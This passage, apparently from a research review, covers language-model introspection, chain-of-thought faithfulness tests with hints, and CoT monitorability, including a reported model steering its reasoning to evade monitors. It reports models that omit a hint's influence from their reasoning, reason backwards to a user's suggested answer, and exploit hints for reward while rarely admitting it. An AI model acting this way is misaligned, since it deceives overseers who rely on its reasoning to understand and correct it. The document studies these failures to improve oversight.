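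This result is unsurprising on its own, because the lens finds directions by their effect on the words a model later writes. In a more informative test, the researchers split concept vectors like Lindsey's into a J-space part and a remainder, as they had done with the intermediate concepts in two-step prompts. The J-space part typically held only 6–7% of a vector's variance. The researchers scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps with fourteen categories of things to think of. A swap succeeded if it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers.

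| What the researchers swapped | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on the J-space. When the researchers again kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

They also ran a version of the injected-thought test. When the model's answer already began with a claim to have detected a thought, the model was most likely to name "elephant", which had also been prominent in the lens while it read the question. When they injected the direction for "lightning" into the user's message, the model named lightning instead, and the rest of the reply changed little. The J-space parts of concept vectors worked almost as well as the lens directions, but the remaining parts produced few correct reports even at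 several times the strength.

This test measures naming, not detection, because the claim of detection was already there. It is still relevant to whether correct answers come only from a tendency to say the word. The injection was in the user's message, not the model's reply, and it took effect when the model had to name its thought. Sonnet 4.5 could evidently retrieve a concept from earlier activations when asked. Lederman and Mahowald's explanation may fit Qwen better than Claude, or may apply mostly to vectors whose reportable part is small.

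If the result holds more widely, a model can report a concept only when part of its representation is in the J-space, however strongly the model's other activations represent it. Those other activations may still be important to what the model writes, as in the passages that Sonnet 4.5 continued in the past tense without "past" in the lists. Asking the model about such a property can bring its name into the J-space, but that changes the state the model is supposed to report. A report shows what the model can bring into the J-space when asked, which may differ from what was there while it worked.

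This might explain Claude's account of addition. If the two parallel routes run outside the J-space, Claude could not report them directly when asked and would describe the textbook method instead. Nobody has tested this, and the workspace paper's arithmetic example shows that at least intermediate results can appear in the J-space. Unlike a number such as 42, a procedure that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit has no token of its own, so a model that could report every intermediate number might still describe the wrong method.

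### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations of themselves with those of outsiders. The equivalent for models is the test of privileged access, which compares a model's explanations of itself with another model's explanations of it. Training makes this test easier to run fairly, because a researcher can train both models on the same data about one of them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this with three kinds of question in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They took the correct answers from standard interpretability methods and trained models to produce them.

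The researchers asked models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, three kinds of question. The first was which inputs activate a given direction in the residual stream. They scored each answer by how well another model could use it to predict the direction's actual activity. The second was what would happen to a prediction if someone replaced part of the model's activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of". For the third, they gave the model a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A", and asked whether and how its answer would change without the hint.

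| Question (score out of 100) | Model to explain | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an activation responds to | Llama | 49.7 | 21.1 |
| Effect of replacing an activation | Llama | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Effect of replacing an activation | Qwen | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Effect of removing a hint | Llama | 18.2 | 33.1 |
| Effect of removing a hint | Qwen | 62.7 | 14.6 |

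Each model explained itself better than another model did in every comparison except one. Qwen predicted the effect of a hint on Llama much better than Llama did. Li and colleagues point out that each model still explained itself better than it explained the other. They count this as a different form of privileged access, which a more capable outsider can overcome. But in the strict sense, a model has privileged access only if it explains itself better than another model explains it, and Llama had none on this question. Hints are also the case closest to what the doctor and the auditor want to know.

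The advantage on the other questions is real, but it may not come from introspection. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative, explained Llama-3.1-8B's activations as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, with a score of 49.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 12.6, or 33.8 when the researchers first trained a map to translate the smaller model's activations into the larger model's format. Similarity between the two models improved the explanations, so a model may have an advantage in explaining itself because it is most similar to itself.

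For the question about replaced activations, the researchers also trained versions that never received the replacement activation. Qwen's score for explaining itself fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, and Llama's from 48.6 to 45.2. Both still scored higher than the outsider that did receive it, so most of the advantage came from the model's weights and not from reading the activation. Because a model shares its tendencies with the copy it is explaining, it can process the same sentence, work out its own answer, and predict that the copy will give the same one.

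Earlier studies disagree on the same point. In work that Lindsey's paper summarises, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations and found that they did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour. Song and colleagues replied that models predict each other better the more alike they are, and found no extra advantage for a model predicting itself. Lindsey thinks that models do predict themselves better than others can, because the model making the prediction and the model being predicted have the same learned concepts, but that this doesn't show that models are aware of their own processing.

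Plunkett and colleagues have evidence that is harder to explain by similarity alone. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for how much each feature of an option should count relative to the others. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense. They might still have inferred the weights from a few imagined choices, which would be a useful kind of self-knowledge.

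### When training teaches reporting

Training can make a model's self-reports much more accurate. The model may have learned to put its state into words, or it may have learned a better theory of how models like it behave. Either would help an auditor in familiar cases. But in an unusual case, such as a hidden motive that appears only with certain users, a report based on the theory would describe how such models usually behave and miss the motive.

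Concept injection can distinguish a real report from an invented one, because the researcher chooses at random what to inject and doesn't change the text. Hahami and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. Its average accuracy rose from 9.6%, roughly chance, to 60.6%. The model couldn't have used a theory about Llama models to identify the sentence the researchers had picked, so it must have learned to use its activations.

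It is less clear how far such training carries over to other questions. Hahami and colleagues also asked the model which of two sentences had the stronger injection, a task it had never practised. Before training, its accuracy was 30.2%, so it chose the weaker injection more often than not. Training raised its accuracy to 52.2%, about what guessing would give (50%). Hahami and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general way of reading disturbances in its own activations, and it did reach 100% at its best combination of layer and strength. But the larger models could already do that without training, and their averages stayed below 50%.

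The kind of vector also mattered, as the same model averaged only 14.9% at finding the right sentence after training on random vectors. Macar and colleagues had more success at extending reports to new content. They left Gemma's weights unchanged and trained a single vector, which they added to its activations in every conversation. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, and the share of trials with both detection and correct naming rose by 54.7, with no false alarms. A single vector can't contain the names of new concepts, so Gemma must already have had much of the information it needed to answer. The researchers think the vector mainly made Gemma more likely to report it.

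Ordinary training can create part of this ability by accident. In OLMo-3.1-32B, accurate yes-or-no detection first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers unrelated to introspection. Before that stage, the model often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none. This is consistent with Rubin and colleagues' finding that a base model can locate an injection, because their question presupposed an injection, while answering a yes-or-no question accurately also requires saying "no" when nothing has happened.

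Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues, who found that models can report an internal signal accurately by relying on other information that usually accompanies it. For example, if hard questions tend to be long, a hypothetical model trained to report when it is unsure could do well by reporting doubt whenever a question is long. Changing the model's uncertainty while keeping the question the same would expose this, because the report would not change. Tang and colleagues found that training on such interventions made models rely less on the accompanying information.

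Li and colleagues' training on hints offers no such guarantee, since both the question and the hint are in the text. The training was still useful. Before it, Qwen said in only 0.4% of cases that removing a hint would change its answer, and afterwards it predicted the exact effect 62.7% of the time. The causal test from *Introspective Interpretability* could show whether the model had learned to report or to predict. If it had learned to report, then training it to ignore hints should change its account of itself without further training in how to explain itself. Li and colleagues trained a copy to explain the original model, which they kept fixed, so the copy's answers describe the model as it was before that training.

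## Does written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can be part of the cause of that answer, because every later token can depend on it. For example, if the model writes "17 × 4 = 68" and then has to add 5, it can take the 68 from the text. A model can't have used an explanation to reach its answer if it wrote the explanation afterwards.

Many researchers treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. But *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that reasoning can come before an answer without affecting it. A model might arrive at an answer while it reads the question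 and then write steps that lead to it.

### Editing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues had a model with 175 billion parameters reason about eight sets of multiple-choice questions, then cut its written reasoning short or inserted a mistake. In one question, 30% of a group of people owned a TV, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. The written steps clearly affected this answer, because when the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%.

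How much the written reasoning mattered varied widely between tasks. On algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of mostly school-level science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The model already got 96% of the easiest set right without any reasoning, so there was little for reasoning to add. Reasoning can also affect answers without improving accuracy much. On a set of logic questions, the model relied on its reasoning more than on most tasks, but its accuracy was only 43% with reasoning, compared with 42% without it.

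Two other edits tested whether the text helps for reasons a reader would miss. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave the model as many tokens to compute with, but accuracy didn't improve. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the model wasn't depending on a code hidden in the exact wording. These results are for a 2023 model, and later models may differ.

When a model's answer stays the same after an edit to its written reasoning, the result is harder to interpret. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* describes 2023 work in which Gao changed a number in the reasoning by up to 3, and some GPT models still got the right answer. The models may not have used the written reasoning, or they may have detected the error and corrected it.

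Editing a model's written reasoning can show whether the reasoning affects the answer, but not whether it is faithful. Reasoning can affect the answer and still leave out another influence. It can also be accurate without having any effect, for example if a model does a sum internally by the same steps that it writes out.

### A hint experiment, step by step

Researchers test whether written reasoning leaves out an influence by adding one to the prompt on purpose. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added features, such as an answer attributed to an expert, that pushed models towards particular answers. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the added features.

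*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out the procedure in a simple form. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's reasoning and its answer, say B. They pick one of the other options at random, say C, and ask again with a sentence in front: "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model now answers C, they check whether the new reasoning mentions the professor. Cases where the model doesn't switch to C are left out of the score:

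$$F=\frac{\text{switches to the hinted option with a mention of the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

Some of these switches would have happened without the hint, because models pick their tokens partly at random. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 60 questions and mentions the hint on 20 of them, so $F$ is 33%. On the same set of questions, it switches to each of the two other options 10 times. About 10 of the 60 switches to the hinted option are then probably due to chance, not the hint. If all 20 mentions belong to the remaining 50, the better estimate is 20 out of 50, or 40%.

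### What a missing mention proves

If answers move towards the hinted option much more often than towards other options, the hint is influencing the model. If the written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, it leaves out a cause of the answer and so fails the coverage test.

The written steps may still be part of how the model reached its answer. The professor's opinion might make the model more likely to write arguments for C, and those arguments might then lead it to answer C. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful in this way without mentioning the hint. One way to check would be to remove the professor's opinion from the question and give the model the reasoning it wrote when the opinion was there. If it still answers C, the arguments are enough to produce the answer.

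A model may fail to mention the hint because it can't report the hint's influence, so the omission isn't evidence that it intended to deceive. Mentioning the hint also doesn't prove that it affected the answer, since a model can bring up the professor's opinion and then choose C for other reasons.

*Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* also looks at the cases the score leaves out, where the model kept its answer. These made up 67–76% of all cases, and many models didn't mention the hint in them either. The paper counts this as hidden unfaithfulness. That seems too strict if the hint had no effect, although mentioning it might still help a monitor.

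### How often do models mention the hint?

The best-known figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length before they answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning isn't necessarily more complete.

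Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a look at the grading code. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of such cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. How a model had been trained predicted its rate better than its size did.

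The figure also depends on how acknowledgements are classified. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and for users' suggestions the classifiers agreed little more than they would by chance. The gap between the best and worst models is much larger than 12.9 points, but smaller differences between models may be due to the classifier.

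How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a user's suggestion 53.9% of the time, so a doctor might not be able to tell from the reasoning whether their own guess had influenced the diagnosis. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 by Cornish and Rogers, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Written reasoning may therefore be least informative about influences with no obvious problem.

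Newer models are harder to test with hints because they follow them less often. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's observation that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. The post argues that such tests are still mostly usable, but each faithfulness rate is based on fewer cases.

### Working backwards from an answer

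A model may use a hint to invent its reasoning steps, which is worse than leaving the hint unmentioned. Suppose a user asks for five times a quantity that is very hard to calculate, and adds that the answer should be 4. A model that can't calculate the quantity can still divide 4 by 5, write 0.8 as though it had calculated the quantity, and multiply by 5 to "confirm" the user's answer, and every line of its working would look normal.

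Anthropic found this pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku using the same kind of attribution graph that showed the model's account of addition was false. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the company's summary of the research, says Claude sometimes starts from the suggested answer and finds intermediate steps that lead to it. The graph covered a single prompt, and the researchers confirmed the result by changing that prompt. This is good evidence that models can reason backwards, but it doesn't show how often they do.

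The written steps in such a case do affect the final answer, since the model multiplies the 0.8 it wrote. Editing the 0.8 might change the result, and the text would then pass the test of causal use without showing where the 0.8 came from. To catch this, an auditor has to change the user's suggestion and see whether the intermediate steps change with it.

### Is the answer settled before the text?

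Researchers can also look for an answer in the activations before it appears in the text. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from the first part of its reasoning: reading the activations with a probe, stopping the model and making it answer at once, and having a separate model judge whether the text had indicated an answer yet. The study used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI.

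On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers accurately predicted the model's final answer from the start, long before the reader of the text could. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of more than 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change.

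On difficult graduate-level science questions, the three methods improved together. The researchers measured the difference in how quickly the probe and the reader gained accuracy as the reasoning went on, where 0 means they kept pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so a gap remained.

The extra text could be the model checking its answer, although the paper's title calls it an act. People who are 90% sure of an answer often check it, and what they write while checking isn't false. Still, the text leaves out how confident the model already was, and most of it wasn't needed. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, the model kept 97% of its accuracy on the recall questions and used 68% fewer tokens.

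Signs of doubt in the text were more informative. Moments when the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation were about half as common in responses where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout. On one question about the programming language Python, the model settled on an answer that was right for an older version, then noticed that the question specified Python 3. The probe's prediction changed at about the same point. Across all responses, though, the researchers found that changes of mind did not consistently appear first in either the text or the activations.

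Other studies find decisions in a model's activations before the written reasoning starts. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models hints and could predict from the activations, before the model wrote its first word, whether it would rationalise the hinted answer.

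A probe alone can't show that a model's decision about whether to call a tool is final. A question about tomorrow's weather makes a call to a weather tool likely, so a probe could predict the call from the topic alone. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (*Therefore I am. I Think*, 2026) therefore also pushed the activations towards the opposite decision. This changed what the model did in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The wide range suggests that in many cases the early signal didn't determine what the model did. When the decision changed, the written reasoning often justified the new one.

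*Why2Speak* (2026) found a case where the written reasoning came before the decision. It used probes of a model's internal state to predict, at four points in the reasoning, whether the model would act or abstain. A probe's score is how often it ranks a random pair of cases correctly, so 0.5 is chance. Three-quarters of the way through, the probes scored 0.64–0.68, not significantly better than a prediction from the text alone (0.631). At the end they scored 0.976. The paper also warns that a probe at the end may only be reading an explanation the model has just written, so agreement between the probe and the explanation is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

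### When the task needs written reasoning

If models skip or embellish their written reasoning mostly when they don't need it, the text should be most reliable on tasks that models can't do without reasoning in writing. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It suggests treating the chain of thought more as a scratchpad that a model uses for hard work than as an account of that work. Planning sabotage without being caught is presumably hard enough that a model would need the scratchpad.

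METR first tested how difficult the earlier clues were by giving models a clue alone and making them answer immediately. The three clues it copied from Anthropic's tests were so simple that every model got the answer at least 99% of the time, and a model has little reason to write about a clue it can understand immediately. METR then wrote harder clues. One was a note in a code repository that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056, but a model would struggle to work that out without writing something down.

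The clues accompanied mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. METR counted the reasoning as faithful in a relaxed sense if it mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of working it out. For the clue "7 + 8 × 2", a model might claim that it dreamt about multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. This misstates where the sum came from, but an auditor can still follow the calculation.

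In 21,272 runs with clues that needed written reasoning, METR found only three where the text plausibly did neither, and those may have been mislabelled. Another model, which saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, detected clue use in 99.3% of cases, and did almost as well when the clue was trivial. Reasoning that omits the clue can evidently still show that something is wrong, for example by reaching a difficult answer with no derivation.

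These rates are less useful for rare behaviour, because the detector also raised false alarms in 3.8% of ordinary runs. If 100 runs in 100,000 used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 3,800 others, so only one flag in 39 would be right. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more often. The results held up against modest attempts to make the models obscure their reasoning.

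Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). According to *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), they found that a model's reasoning was more faithful when the model needed it to complete the task. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that needing the reasoning isn't enough to make monitoring safe.

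The argument also applies only to tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes a model's *need* to reason in text from its *propensity* to do so, and observes that the usual tests of faithfulness don't separate them. A model that writes out its reasoning without needing to may stop after further training, but one that needs the text can't stop without getting worse at the task, unless it becomes able to do more of the work internally.

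### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI measures how much a reader can learn from a model's reasoning by asking a second model, the monitor, about what the first one did. In some tests, researchers add a hint and the monitor has to say whether the hint influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps taken or predict a property of the result, such as whether code passes its tests by cheating. The score depends on both how often the monitor detects a behavior when it is present and how often it correctly reports that the behavior is absent, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything.

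In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues had a model rate whether people could follow the reasoning of several leading models and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. The leading models scored highly on both, although the method doesn't test models that try to evade it.

By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the drop to shorter reasoning. Astra more often writes little or nothing before it answers, and when its reasoning is longer, monitors mostly do about as well as they did with Sol. OpenAI concludes that Astra has less need and less propensity to reason in text.

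In some tests the problem remained even with longer reasoning. On a set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted the answers of Astra, a leading model, but the grounds given in its reasoning looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a reader of the answer might learn something that the reasoning left out.

Astra is also much better at controlling its written reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. For one trivia question, the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer.

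The mug example shows that a model can recall an answer while writing text that has little to do with it. It doesn't show that Astra could plan something complicated while describing a desk, and OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text. OpenAI therefore thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It adds that most of its worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and says it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are well behaved.

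This is less reassuring the more a model can do without writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that Astra can complete with no written reasoning, and describes the result as a rough guess. Design changes could raise that limit. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before each word. The experts it interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on keeping reasoning readable.

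### How training changes the text

Developers can also make reasoning less informative by rewarding a model when its reasoning looks acceptable, because the model can learn to write acceptable text without changing its behavior. OpenAI's policy is to hide the reasoning from its graders during training so that they can't reward the model for how the reasoning looks.

That removes one reason to write misleading text, but doesn't give the model a reason to write complete text. Young reports that when Chen, Benton and colleagues trained models that could earn rewards by exploiting hints, the models learned to exploit them but mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases. Boppana and colleagues think that training on results alone explains much of what they found. Such training favours relevant and mostly true reasoning because it helps a model reach right answers, but it doesn't reward the model for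 telling the reader early that the answer is already settled.

*Drop the Act* (2026) tried to reward reasoning that isn't performative by filtering a model's training examples with a probe on the activations. The measured rate of performative reasoning fell from 26.7% to 7.6% on coding problems, but only from 52.7% to 46.8% when the model used tools. The effect on coding ability was unclear, since accuracy was higher than in ordinary training by one measure and lower by another. A model trained against a probe might also learn to change the activations that the probe reads while its reasoning stays just as performative.

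### The shorter version that users see

The studies above mostly examined the written reasoning itself, but people who use commercial products may see only a condensed version, as Codex users do. This summary omits details from reasoning that already leaves out part of the model's state.

Summarizing written reasoning can hide more of what influenced the answer. If the reasoning mentions 40% of the hints that changed an answer, and a summary preserves half of those mentions, a user learns about only 20% of the hints. A summary can't reveal an influence that the reasoning never mentioned, except through a guess, and it can add mistakes. Written reasoning was worth testing because changing it could change the answer, but rewriting a summary has no such effect because the model has already computed the answer from the full text.

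Young's comparison of reasoning with final answers gives some idea of how much a shorter account can leave out. A keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it in the answer. But part of the gap may arise simply because answers are shorter and because a keyword search also counts reasoning that mentions a hint only to dismiss it.

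A developer could measure the loss directly by running a hint experiment and counting how often the full reasoning and its summary each mention the hint. A Codex user can't do this because the full reasoning is encrypted, but they can still remove the suspected influence from the prompt and run the model again.

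## What does a model gain from seeing a summary of its own state?

Developers can show a summary to the model as well as to its users by putting it into the model's context. The summary might contain facts about the context, such as how large each part is and how long it has been there, or measurements of the model's activations. Software can calculate both, so a model can benefit from either without examining itself.

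### A panel for working memory

An agent on a long task fills its context with tool results and has to decide which ones to keep. It can read each result, but the text doesn't include a token count. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, asked four models to estimate token counts during real tasks. The models' median errors for the whole context ranged from 43% to 84%, and their estimates were almost unrelated to the true sizes. Their median errors for single blocks of text were smaller, at 24–37%.

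Xu and colleagues built VISTA, which divides the context into numbered blocks and adds a panel listing each block's size, age, type and status, along with the remaining token budget. The agent can archive a block, which moves the exact text to a file and replaces it with a short note written by the agent. The agent can later reread all or part of the file. If the context goes over budget, the software disables the agent's other tools until the agent makes room.

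According to *VISTA*, the documentation published with the code, software recalculates the panel after every step from the same token counts used to enforce the budget. The panel therefore doesn't depend on the model's introspection. When the models could see the panel, their errors about total size fell to zero, but this shows only that they can copy a number. It would be more useful to know whether they make better decisions with the panel.

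The main test was *LOCA-bench* (2026), which varies how much material an agent must handle. Its 75 tasks include finding the students who need a reminder and emailing them. Xu and colleagues also used BrowseComp-Plus, which requires research in a fixed collection of documents, and GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system completed. ReAct is a simple agent loop that drops old text when its context window is full, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

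| System | LOCA-bench | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 22.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 |
| Claude Code | 42.7 | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| Automatic archiving, with recovery | 44.0 | 45.3 | 63.6 |
| VISTA without the panel | 37.3 | 50.0 | 68.5 |
| VISTA without recovery | 45.3 | 43.3 | 72.1 |
| VISTA | 50.7 | 58.0 | 73.3 |

The fairer way to measure the panel's effect is to compare VISTA with and without it, since both versions have the same tools for archiving and recovering text. Comparing VISTA with ReAct mixes the effect of the panel with the effect of those tools. On LOCA-bench, adding the panel raised the number of completed tasks from 28 to 38 out of 75. That difference could be partly luck, but the panel also helped on the other two benchmarks.

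The agent's behaviour suggests why the panel helped. With the panel, the agent archived text 69 times across the LOCA-bench tasks instead of 255, read archived text back 105 times instead of 57, and processed 2.86 million tokens per task instead of 5.25 million. On this benchmark, an agent that chose what to archive without knowing the sizes did worse than software that archived automatically. Rewording the instructions or changing the panel's layout made little difference, so the gain probably came from the information rather than the particular wording or layout.

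VISTA's advantage over Claude Code is less certain. VISTA solved 13 LOCA-bench tasks that Claude Code did not, and Claude Code solved 7 that VISTA did not. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about a quarter of the time. Of Claude Code's runs, 22 ended in errors, which counted as failures, while 20 of VISTA's ran out of time.

VISTA helped most when the context contained a lot of material. With 8,000 tokens of material, VISTA completed 86.7% of LOCA-bench tasks, compared with 84.0% for ReAct. With 128,000 tokens, VISTA completed 50.7% and ReAct completed 22.7%.

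### What knowing the sizes is worth

Xu and colleagues use a simplified case to calculate how much worse an agent does when it doesn't know the sizes of its blocks. The agent has $n$ blocks and has run out of room. One block is $\kappa$ times as large as each of the others, and the agent won't need it again. Archiving that block alone would free enough room. The agent would have to archive $\kappa$ of the smaller blocks to free the same amount, and it will need all of them later.

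Let $Z$ be the number of needed blocks the agent archives by mistake, and $I$ the number of bits of information it has about which block is the large one. Then, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[Z]\;\ge\;\kappa\left(1-\frac{I+1}{\log_2\frac{n-\kappa}{\kappa}}\right)$$

whenever the right-hand side is positive. Suppose there are 100 blocks and the large one is ten times the size of the others. For an agent with no information, the formula gives a minimum of about 6.8 mistakes. An agent that archives blocks in random order actually makes 9.45 on average. A list of sizes supplies $\log_2 100\approx6.6$ bits, which is enough to identify the large block immediately, so an agent with the list needn't make any mistakes.

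In this example, the largest block is always the one the agent can do without, but on a real task it might be the table that contains the answer. The panel doesn't show how important a block is, so the agent still has to judge that from the text. This is why it also matters that the agent can recover what it archives. In one LOCA-bench run, the agent archived a large export of an email inbox and later read the exact text back to complete its final action. A summary might have left out the details it needed.

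Training can provide some of the same benefit. When Xu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to manage its context, it became better at recognising when its context needed managing, without seeing the panel. On BrowseComp-Plus, the untrained model completed 13.3% of tasks. VISTA raised this to 20.0% without training and 31.3% with it. A more standard method of training an agent to use archiving tools reached 27.3%. So a model can learn to estimate some of what the panel shows, but giving it the numbers is easier.

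### Do agents act on the state they display?

Many agents also keep written reasons, memories and constraints in their context. An agent could display all of these and still choose its actions out of habit. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) tests for this by changing the item that should decide an action and checking whether the action changes to match.

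The agent has to pick from six codes, which include choosing option A or B, refusing, waiting, and keeping to an earlier commitment. Before each run, the researcher fixes the action that should follow from the change and keeps that label out of the prompt. For example, if a new constraint forbids both options, the agent should refuse. If the only change is an irrelevant remark, it should do what it would have done anyway. The score for each kind of item subtracts unnecessary changes from correct ones:

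$$B = P(\text{expected action}\mid\text{relevant change}) - P(\text{changed action}\mid\text{irrelevant change})$$

A hypothetical agent that follows 90% of relevant changes and reacts to 5% of irrelevant ones scores 0.85, the difference between the two rates. If the second rate weren't subtracted, an agent could score well on some tests just by changing its response often.

Jia collected 57,816 scored records from seven sets of events. An agent with its memory, reasons, self-description and constraints switched on scored far higher than one that had none of these and chose more randomly. The smallest gap in any set was 0.832. This comparison is less impressive than it looks because, as Jia acknowledges, the second agent also had less of the information it needed.

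Controls on four open models are more informative. One control gave the model the decisive item from a different event, so the prompt looked normal but contained the wrong information. Accuracy was 0.895 lower on average than with the right item. Another control chose actions at the same rates as the full agent but without seeing the decisive item. Its accuracy was 0.593 lower, so the full agent did more than repeat its most common actions.

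In the strictest test, Jia removed the decisive item completely from the prompts of Qwen2.5-32B, and accuracy fell from 99.8% to 3.7%. Removing it less thoroughly lowered accuracy by only about 4 percentage points on average across the four models. The remaining text may have contained enough clues to replace the missing item. An agent can therefore appear not to use an item when it got the same information elsewhere.

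Jia also gave two commercial models only the decisive item, and both chose the expected action every time. But the item effectively contained the action code, so this result mostly shows that the models could follow a clear instruction.

More worryingly, when the item came from another event, GPT-5.4-mini followed it 95.8% of the time and Qwen3-max 53.3%. The correct item was missing, so waiting would have been safer than acting. Jia added a small program that checked whether the item belonged to the current event and made the agent wait if it didn't. Both models then followed the wrong item in only 3.3% of cases. The program could detect an item from another event, but not a false item from the current event.

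### What the score can't show

Jia specifies that "causal" here refers to changes an experimenter makes to the prompt. The score shows that an agent's action depends on an item in its context, but not how the model uses that item internally or whether its written reason is faithful. Choosing among six codes is also much simpler than a real task with many possible actions.

In a test on real software problems, six models read 300 bug reports and had to name the files that needed changing. Jia tried to predict whether the right file would be among a model's first three choices. Predictions based on information such as the model's identity, its stated confidence and the consistency of its answers ranked a success above a failure 87.3% of the time. Adding the state-binding score raised this to 93.5%, with a gain for all six models. However, an answer didn't count as a success if the model had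 followed an item from the wrong event, which is the same error the binding score is meant to detect. The score may therefore have predicted success partly because of how success was defined. The main test also didn't require the models to fix the bugs.

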